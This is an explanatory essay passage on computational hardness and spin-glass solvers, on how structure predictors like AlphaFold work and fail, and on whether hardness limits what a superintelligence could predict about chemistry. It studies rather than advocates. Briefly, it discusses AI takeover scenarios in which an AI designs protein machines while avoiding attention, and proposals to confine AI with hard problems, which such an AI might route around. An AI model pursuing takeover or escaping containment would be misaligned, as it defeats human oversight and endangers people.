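In *Deep reinforced learning heuristic tested on spin-glass ground states*, Boettcher (2023) compared this formula with Fan and colleagues' results for L = 10, 15 and 20. The energies Fan and colleagues found were too high, and the error grew with L. It stayed below about 1%, but some uses of ground states require much more accuracy. For instance, physicists calculate the energy of a boundary between two regions by subtracting two almost equal ground-state energies.

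Fan and colleagues replied in May that the comparison was unfair because they had given every method only 20,000 starting configurations. With 650,000, about 2% of the number reported for parallel tempering, their method matched the formula at L = 10. They did not report this check for L = 15 or 20, where Boettcher had found larger errors.

Later work combined neural networks with established methods. In *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization*, Del Bono, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zamponi (2025) trained a network on 131,072 configurations of one sample at a high temperature. The network then proposed complete new configurations at a slightly lower temperature, and single-spin flips improved them. They repeated these steps at successively lower temperatures, retraining the network each time. Without the single-spin flips, the method almost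 always failed on a hard sample.

Del Bono and colleagues compared their neural method with population annealing, which cools many copies of a system together and duplicates those with low energy. Population annealing was faster on most lattices of 10³ spins, though the neural method did better on some hard ones. On ten lattices of 14³ spins, the neural method was clearly faster. They used the same settings at both sizes, but halving or tripling the population did not seem to help population annealing. They did not test parallel tempering, or prove that the lowest energies they found for the larger lattices were the lowest possible.

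*Scalable Physics-Inspired Transformers for Spin Glasses* (Zhong, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the same ten lattices. Its median time to reliably find the lowest known energy was 752 seconds, compared with 724 seconds for Del Bono and colleagues' method. Each method was faster on five lattices. A more powerful network doesn't necessarily search faster. On the lattice that took the older method longest, the transformer needed 3,375 seconds, while a much simpler network trained in the new way needed 343.

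These networks learn about one set of couplings at a time. Zhong and colleagues have to train a new network for each set and each target temperature, so the training is part of the search.

Networks that train on many instances and then solve new ones have been less successful on random problems. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, compared such networks with classical methods on satisfiability and colouring. One classical method, focused Metropolis search, changes only variables that appear in broken constraints. The table shows the percentage of solvable test instances, with up to 256 variables, that each method solved:

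| Problem | Best neural network | Focused Metropolis search |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 92.4% | 99.98% |
| 4-SAT | 66.6% | 95.2% |
| Colouring with 3 colours | 92.5% | 99.96% |
| Colouring with 5 colours | 68.7% | 80.7% |

The neural networks did even worse on problems larger than those in their training data. Large random 4-SAT formulas usually have solutions up to about 9.93 clauses per variable. Skenderi and colleagues estimate that focused Metropolis search finds solutions up to about 9.8, and the best neural network up to about 9.1. *Unrealized Expectations* (2025) compares learned methods with KaMIS, a classical program, at finding the largest independent set in a graph, and discusses why most of them can't beat it. On random graphs where every node has the same number of connections, a method that uses only nearby information can find an independent set at most about half the maximum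 size. This limit doesn't necessarily apply when a neural network is combined with a wider search.

### Quantum annealers

A quantum annealer uses superconducting circuits as spins. A strong sideways field first puts each spin into a mixture of up and down. The device then weakens this field while strengthening the programmed couplings. If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the device, the spins end in the ground state, but the time required can grow exponentially for hard instances.

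Conventional solvers still do very well on instances built for D-Wave's quantum annealers. Rehfeldt and colleagues solved 80 instances, each with 2,049 spins connected like those in an earlier generation of these machines. Their program proved each answer optimal in less than nine seconds on a single thread.

D-Wave's best-known recent claim concerns a different task, simulating how quantum spin glasses behave when the sideways field changes within nanoseconds. In *Beyond-Classical Computation in Quantum Simulation* (2025), Andrew King and colleagues set out to reproduce the correlations between spins at the end of the change, whether or not the spins had reached their ground state. They compared an annealer with several classical methods and estimated that a supercomputer would need nearly a million years to match the annealer's largest simulations.

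Two groups responded the same month with better classical simulations. Joseph Tindall and colleagues simulated more than 300 spins with modest computing resources, using tensor networks, which store a quantum state as many small linked tables and discard the weakest correlations. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo simulated three-dimensional systems of up to 128 spins, using a compact formula with adjustable parameters to describe the state. D-Wave's researchers replied that neither group had covered all the lattices, sizes and measurements in their experiment.

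The dispute doesn't affect the NP-hardness results. The million-year estimate applied to the classical methods that King and colleagues considered, and a better method can reduce it without contradicting any theorem.

### How structure predictors use related proteins

A protein structure predictor trains once and then works on new sequences, unlike the neural networks for spin glasses that have to be retrained for each sample. It can do this because natural proteins share an evolutionary history. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind described in 2021, learned from the experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank, which then held about 170,000 entries. It also trained on hundreds of thousands of its own confident predictions for other sequences.

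To predict a new structure, AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. Suppose that in some relatives one position has a positive charge and another a negative charge, while in others both charges are reversed. The two amino acids probably touch, so a change in one would weaken the protein unless the other changed too. Many such pairs give a rough map of which parts of the chain are close together. The network combines this map with patterns from known structures to calculate the positions of the atoms.

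The main test of these programs is CASP, a competition held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. At CASP16 in 2024, the best groups predicted the overall fold of every individual folding unit correctly, so the assessors of single proteins considered predicting these units nearly solved. Programs still had difficulty with irregular regions and with shapes that depend on a partner molecule.

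AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on related sequences. John Jumper and colleagues, who developed it, found that its accuracy fell substantially with fewer than about 30 of them and improved little beyond about 100.

Related sequences may help AlphaFold 2 mainly with the search. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave it candidate structures without any related sequences, and it ranked good candidates above bad ones very accurately. They concluded that the network had learned an approximate energy function and used the evolutionary information in related sequences to find the right region of possible shapes. If so, these sequences supply much of what an energy-minimising program would have to find by searching.

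### Where structure predictors fail

Some programs predict the structures of orphan proteins, which have no known relatives, using a protein language model, a network trained to fill in missing amino acids in millions of sequences. ESMFold, which Meta's researchers described in 2023, uses such a model instead of aligning related sequences. It is much less accurate for sequences that the language model predicts poorly, so it still depends on patterns learned from other proteins. In 2022, Ratul Chowdhury and colleagues reported that RGN2, another program of this type, outperformed AlphaFold 2 on orphan proteins, though orphans remained harder to predict than proteins with many relatives.

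Designed proteins also lack natural relatives, but predictors often do well on them. Designers usually choose regular shapes and sequences that strongly favour the intended fold. Many also discard sequences for which AlphaFold predicts a different shape. In 2023, Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues found that this kind of filtering increased the success rate of designing binding proteins nearly tenfold. Predictors therefore do well on designed proteins partly because designers select sequences that the predictors can handle.

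AlphaFold 2 can also miss the effects of mutations that disrupt folding. In 2022, Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave it sequences with single mutations known to do this, and it still predicted nearly the normal structures. A mutant has almost the same relatives as the original protein, so the program's input contains little evidence of the change. But in 2023, John McBride and colleagues found that small changes in its predictions often matched the measured effects of single mutations on structure. Predicting a slight shift in a stable protein is easier than predicting that it will no longer fold.

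A fold-switching protein can take two very different shapes with the same sequence. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 such proteins that were probably in its training data. More than 280,000 predictions yielded both shapes for only 35% of the proteins. AlphaFold succeeded on one of seven fold switchers outside the training data. The researchers found signs that it had memorised some structures, and its confidence scores did not separate high-energy from low-energy shapes.

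### Why success on natural proteins is compatible with NP-hardness

Structure predictors solve what complexity theorists call a promise problem, in which a method has to succeed only on inputs guaranteed to have some property. The promise here is roughly that the sequence evolved and has a stable shape. Predictors also do better if the protein has relatives or resembles a protein in the training data. The hardness proofs for folding models don't restrict inputs in this way, and the artificial chains they use meet none of these conditions.

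AlphaFold 2 runs in time polynomial in the chain's length, so if it returned the lowest-energy fold for every chain in an NP-hard model, P would equal NP. Its success on natural proteins is a much weaker result than solving every chain in such a model.

Nobody has proved that the promise makes the problem easy, and a single native state is not enough to make it easy. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 that satisfiability stays hard even if every formula has at most one solution. An efficient method for finding that solution would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

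A predictor is also trained to match experimental structures rather than to minimise energy. The correct prediction for alpha-lytic protease is therefore its working shape, even though the unfolded state has lower free energy.

AlphaFold's confidence score estimates how closely a prediction will match an experimental structure. It gives no lower limit on the energy, so even a score of 100% would not prove that the chain has no lower-energy fold. Both branch-and-cut and Backofen and Will's program can prove that no lower-energy solution exists, but only for simplified models whose energy functions are known exactly.

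## Whether hardness limits what a superintelligence could predict about living chemistry

A hardness theorem applies to every algorithm, including any that only a superintelligence would think of. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the technology investment firm Pebblebed, argues that intractable problems will restrict an AI just as they restrict people, because such problems are common in nature too. Chemistry is an obvious test of this claim, since an AI would need to predict what molecules do in order to cure a disease or build a new organism.

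### The cost of calculating chemistry

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that simulating how drugs act in the body and designing new materials by computer are still hard, even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s. Naam also listed protein folding as a hard problem, but AlphaFold has since made it much easier for natural proteins. Naam's main point is that an exact calculation has to solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for all the electrons at once, which is impractical for more than a few.

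Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of atoms. If each electron can be at 10 positions along each of three axes, it has 1,000 possible positions, and the joint quantum state of all 28 needs a number for each of the 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ combinations. Electrons are identical, so many of these numbers repeat, but more than 10⁵⁴ different ones remain, which is over 10,000 times the number of atoms in the Earth.

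Chemists use approximations instead. A good test of these is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a solid cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED. The local density approximation (LDA), a simple form of density functional theory, treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform gas. Its cost grows roughly as N³ for N electrons. A more accurate method called GW describes the repulsion between electrons better, and its usual cost grows as N⁴. If LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons and the methods differ only in how they scale, the times are:

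| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often underestimates the band gap by a factor of two or more. Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues reported in 2006 that a careful version of GW came much closer but was still wrong by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

Small errors in energy matter even more in living cells, because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At 300 K, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so an error of 0.1 electronvolts in an energy barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of e^(0.1/0.026), or nearly 50.

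A plan with more steps is also more likely to contain an error. In some scenarios of AI takeover, an AI designs working molecular machines out of proteins without trial runs. If the design depends on ten independent predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The AI would probably have to experiment, which takes time and might attract attention.

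None of this depends on NP-hardness. A computation that scales as N⁴ takes polynomial time, but the table shows that it is still infeasible for 10,000 electrons. The hardness results give another reason to doubt that a better method will always be found, since even a quantum computer probably can't find every quantum ground state efficiently.

Naam extends the argument from molecules to AI. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as the square of its level, an AI twice as capable as the team that built it can design a successor only √2 times as capable as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next gain is 19%, and all these gains multiply to a factor of 2, so there is no runaway growth. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the question is more like estimating the number of alien civilisations, which depends on a series of probabilities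 that nobody knows precisely.

### Ways round a complexity bound

The essayist Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Naam's model holds the amount of computation fixed, although a capable AI could acquire more. How much this helps depends on how fast the computation needed grows with the number of electrons, N. A million times the computing power lets a predictor handle 100 times as many electrons if the computation needed grows as N³, and 32 times as many if it grows as N⁴. If it doubles with every added electron, the predictor can handle only 20 more.

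Gwern's broader point is that complexity theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and that many quoted costs belong to particular algorithms. An AI could avoid such a bound in seven ways. The examples of delivery routes and photographs below are Gwern's, and the others come from chemistry:

| Way round the bound | Example |
|---|---|
| Use a better algorithm or a different kind of computer | Simulate electrons on a quantum computer |
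| Accept a small chance of error | Run a folding simulation several times and take the most common result |
| Do well on typical cases | Solvers have found the shortest route through 85,900 points |
| Specialise | Predict only the shapes of proteins that evolved |
| Accept a nearly optimal answer | A route through 1,904,711 cities is within 0.0474% of the shortest |
| Change the problem | Choose a protein that is easy to predict |
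| Solve problems that people can't | Work out where a photograph was taken from its pixels |

Gwern also argues that a small advantage in prediction can have large effects, because advantages can multiply over a long series of actions. In the ten-step design, raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99% raises the chance of getting all ten right from 35% to 90%.

The list gives many possible ways around a hardness theorem, but it doesn't show that any of them leads to accurate predictions about a given molecule. Whether a fast and accurate approximation exists for the electrons in a large enzyme is a mathematical question, and greater intelligence can't change the answer. Gwern concludes only that complexity classes show no agent is omnipotent, and that anyone who wants a tighter limit has to study the particular tasks, data and resources involved.

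### What fast folding proves

A popular argument in online debates about AI holds that a superintelligence should be able to predict protein folding. The reasoning is that proteins fold in cells using only ordinary physics, which isn't known to solve NP-hard problems, so protein folding can't be NP-hard.

Taken literally, the conclusion is false, because finding the lowest-energy fold in the HP model is NP-hard. The argument fails because NP-hardness is a property of the general problem, which covers every possible chain, while a cell folds only particular chains, and these can stop short of their minimum energy just as a soap film can. An ordinary physical process can also solve an instance of an NP-hard problem if the instance is small or the process runs long enough.

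For sequences that do fold, however, the argument can lead to a theorem. Suppose that every chain in some infinite family folds within a time that grows only polynomially with its length n. A simulation calculates the forces between at most about n² pairs of atoms at each step, and the number of steps is proportional to the folding time, so it finds the folded state in polynomial time. The simulation is randomised because it includes the random motion caused by heat. Predicting the folds of that family therefore can't be NP-hard unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. This assumes that an ordinary computer can calculate the forces accurately enough. If it can't, a quantum computer might still run the simulation, and the conclusion would then be about quantum algorithms.

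The theorem says nothing about arbitrary sequences, because a random chain may never settle into one shape.

A generous estimate suggests that evolution could not have found the foldable sequences by brute force, even in billions of years, though some people argue that it could have. About 10³⁰ bacteria live on Earth. If each had divided once a day for 4 billion years and tried 4,000 new protein sequences per division, they would have tried about 6 × 10⁴⁵ sequences. That is only about twice the number of possible chains of 35 amino acids, which is about 3 × 10⁴⁵, and most proteins are several times longer.

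The sequences already tried must therefore have given evolution some guidance. If folding worked like a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that any change to the input gives an apparently unrelated output, replacing one amino acid would produce an unrelated shape, and small improvements could not accumulate. The fact that they did accumulate is good evidence that similar sequences tend to have similar shapes among those evolution has tried, but it is not evidence about the rest of the possible sequences.

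An engineer also has to find a sequence that produces a chosen result, which a folding molecule does not. This can be much harder than prediction, just as finding an input that makes a logic circuit output 1 can be much harder than running the circuit. But a huge number of sequences will usually work, so the engineer can choose one whose energy landscape funnels strongly toward the folded shape, and then even a rough simulation gives the right shape.

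### A reasoner without the data

Critics of the argument from evolution point out that evolution was not subject to the kind of time limit used in complexity theory. Its success shows that a tractable subset of sequences exists, but not that an algorithm could identify or exploit that subset from scratch. On this view, AlphaFold worked because evolution had already selected the easy cases, and because it learned their regularities from an enormous amount of data.

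In complexity theory, an advice string is extra information that an algorithm can use on every input of a given length, however much work went into producing it. The learned parameters of a structure predictor play a similar role. Training may take a great deal of computation, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each new protein.

Predictors trained on evolved proteins often do well on designed proteins that have no natural relatives, so some of these critics go too far when they add that such predictors are bound to fail on everything else. If P ≠ NP, any fast algorithm for an NP-hard folding model must fail on some inputs, but NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how common those inputs are.

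A superintelligence that had never seen a protein structure or a set of related sequences could still simulate the chain. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues simulated 12 small proteins atom by atom, and the proteins folded even though the force rules didn't include the folded structures. But chemists adjust those rules to match laboratory measurements as well as quantum calculations. A superintelligence without such measurements would have to derive the forces from quantum mechanics, where it would face the same trade-off between computing time and accuracy as with band gaps. Predicting the fold of a natural protein would take much more computation without data, but no known hardness theorem makes it infeasible.

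### What a theorem needs before it limits a predictor

A hardness theorem limits what someone can predict about the world only if all of the following are true:

1. **The instances keep growing.** The theorem describes how cost rises with size. If nature supplies only instances up to a certain size, the cost might stay manageable throughout.
2. **Hard cases occur in nature.** The hard inputs in a worst-case proof may never arise outside it.
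3. **The predictor needs an exact answer.** A biologist may need to know a shape to within an ångström, which doesn't require proof that no other shape has lower energy.
4. **No experiment can supply the answer.** If someone can make the molecule and measure it, the molecule does the work that the computer can't.
5. **The assumption behind the theorem holds.** Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but researchers had also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis before the machine-checked refutations of October 2026.

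If one of these fails, the prediction may still be difficult, but not because of the theorem. The band-gap calculations, for example, are already slow and inaccurate for crystals unrelated to any hardness proof.

### Cryptography makes its hard cases on purpose

Codes come much closer than molecules to meeting these conditions. Their designers choose the key length and draw keys at random from a set on which the underlying problem seems to be hard. A nearly correct key is usually useless. P ≠ NP alone would not make a code secure, because it implies only that some instances are hard, and a code is secure only if nearly all its keys are hard to find.

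Pebblebed recommends cryptography as a model for AI safety, with hard problems used to confine any intelligence, however capable. But even good encryption is often vulnerable to attacks that avoid the mathematics. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used, such as intercepting computers in the mail, tapping cables and stealing keys.

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematical problem behind HAWK. It reduced the expected work needed to break the smallest version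 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

The computation needed for the new attack still grows exponentially, so larger keys remain safe in practice, and doubling the key length would restore the original level of security. A natural molecule's size is fixed, so nobody can enlarge it to keep it unpredictable. Researchers completely broke another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. They did not name the methods or explain the attacks. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics.

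Those weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's earlier work on lattices, the regular grids of points behind many post-quantum codes. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) writes that Anthropic had earlier announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles meant to withstand quantum computers. He also sees no immediate threat.

Other codes have resisted attack much better. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles a message in 10 rounds. Claude's improved attack works only on a version with 7 rounds, and it requires the encrypted forms of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

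Cryptographers deliberately look for hard instances and spend years trying to solve them, and some still turn out to be easier than expected. Claims that natural molecules are hard to predict have had far less of this testing, so they are weaker grounds for confidence that a superintelligence will fail to predict them.

### Chaos is a different limit

A chaotic system can be unpredictable even if it is easy to compute. One example is to start with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly double it and drop the whole-number part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point, so 0.1011001 becomes 0.011001. If we measure the starting number to 20 binary digits, then after 20 steps we know only that the result is between 0 and 1. No computer can help, because we didn't measure the digits we need. In a hard 3-SAT instance, by contrast, we have all the information and lack only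 the time to work out the answer.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos would limit what a superintelligence could predict even with unlimited computing power. With that much power, computational hardness would not be an obstacle to solving any finite problem that has an algorithm. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about 10 days. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 days of useful prediction. Quantum uncertainty eventually prevents any further improvement.

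Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year, but the average for the season is easy to estimate. In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

Protein folding can have a predictable result even though the motion is chaotic. Two simulations of a protein that start from almost identical atomic positions soon diverge, but if the chain has a strong funnel, both reach the same native state. A chain with many deep traps is less predictable, because a tiny difference at the start may determine where it gets stuck.

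A superintelligence might also control an unstable process instead of predicting it. Gwern traces this idea to John von Neumann's thoughts about the weather. Biologists do something similar when they add a chemical that switches a gene on, without forecasting when the gene would switch on by itself.

### The fold of a natural protein

Computational hardness gives almost no reason to expect a limit on what a superintelligence could predict about living chemistry. The theorem requires proteins whose length can grow without bound, which natural proteins don't do. Even titin, a muscle protein with more than 30,000 amino acids, consists mostly of small modules that fold separately. Nobody has shown that natural proteins include hard cases. Useful predictions can also tolerate small errors, and laboratories can measure a protein's shape. Existing predictors already succeed on most individual folding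 units.

A superintelligence could still struggle to predict what the protein does. An enzyme's speed depends on energy barriers that involve its electrons, and a small error in estimating a barrier greatly changes the predicted rate. The obstacle here is the accuracy of quantum approximations, which might improve.

### The fold of a random chain of 300 amino acids

There are 20³⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹⁰, possible chains of 300 amino acids, so almost every one that a computer picks at random will never have evolved. Related sequences can't help predict its fold, and it may not have a single fold. "What is its fold?" could also mean at least two things.

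One question is which shape has the lowest energy. At the earlier estimate of 1.5 compact shapes per amino acid, the chain has about 7 × 10⁵² compact shapes, and a computer checking 10¹⁸ per second would need about 2 × 10²⁷ years to try them all. But no theorem shows that a typical chain requires such a search. Backofen and Will's program can prove that a lattice fold has the lowest energy without trying every shape. Nobody has found a comparable method for realistic forces or proved that none can exist.

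The other question is what shape the chain will have after, say, one second in water. Simulating that second at 2.5 femtoseconds per step takes 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, a large but fixed amount of work that doesn't involve finding the lowest-energy shape. If the chain has many traps, different copies of it will end up in different shapes, and the best possible answer is a list of shapes with their probabilities. Estimating those probabilities takes many simulations.

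An AI with access to a laboratory could also have the chain made, since a gene for it needs only 900 DNA bases, and then measure it. The experiment will often also show if the chain clumps together or has no stable shape.

### The behaviour of a whole cell

A bacterium such as *E. coli* contains roughly 10¹¹ atoms and, under good conditions, divides every 20 minutes. Simulating every atom for that long takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ steps. If each atom needs 1,000 operations per step, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about 1.5 million years.

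This amount of computation is very large, but it grows only in proportion to the number of atoms and the length of time simulated, so it isn't a case of NP-hardness. Simulating the cell in real time would also be difficult, because light travels less than a micrometre in one 2.5-femtosecond step. Processors would have to exchange signals over distances smaller than the cell itself, unless the computer could skip steps.

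A practical model of a cell has to leave out most of the atoms, and might record only the number of copies of each protein and how fast the proteins react. Heninger and Johnson warn that such simplifications can fail if small-scale chaos affects large-scale behaviour, in which case the model needs more detail. Their warning is about neurons, and they say nobody yet knows how far it applies to the brain as a whole.

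Chance matters in bacteria too. A cell may contain only a few copies of some molecules, so whether a gene switches on can depend on a single collision. Two cells with the same DNA in the same liquid can therefore behave differently. A superintelligence might predict how fast a colony grows, because that rate is an average over millions of cells, but be unable to predict when one particular cell will divide.

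The hardness theorems for chemical reaction networks give little further reason to think a superintelligence couldn't predict a cell's chemistry, because they assume that the number of molecules can grow without limit, which is impossible in a cell. Biologists can also find out what a cell does by growing it and watching, although an experiment on a human body is much slower and riskier than one on bacteria.

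### The proteins of an unseen organism

Suppose someone discovers a microbe in a deep rock layer and asks a superintelligence which proteins the microbe uses, without providing a sample. The superintelligence can make some general predictions. If the microbe is related to known life, it almost certainly has ribosomes, which build proteins, and enzymes that copy DNA. The superintelligence can make further guesses from the microbe's temperature and food supply.

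The exact protein sequences would be much harder to predict. A microbe might have 4,000 kinds of protein, each about 300 amino acids long. Specifying one of 20 amino acids takes about 4.3 bits, so listing all the sequences takes about 5 million bits. Known biology makes many sequences more likely than others, but it doesn't determine which of several equally good alternatives the microbe's ancestors happened to acquire. If each protein had only ten equally likely versions, independent of one another, the chance of guessing them all correctly would be 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

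More computing power can't improve those odds, because the missing information is a record of what happened. Even for a much simpler system, such as a particular block of silicon, an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation can't give the band gap if nobody knows what impurities the block contains.

A sample of the microbe's DNA would supply most of the missing information. The superintelligence could use it to work out the likely protein sequences and predict the proteins' shapes. Existing programs already predict shapes well when a protein has known relatives.
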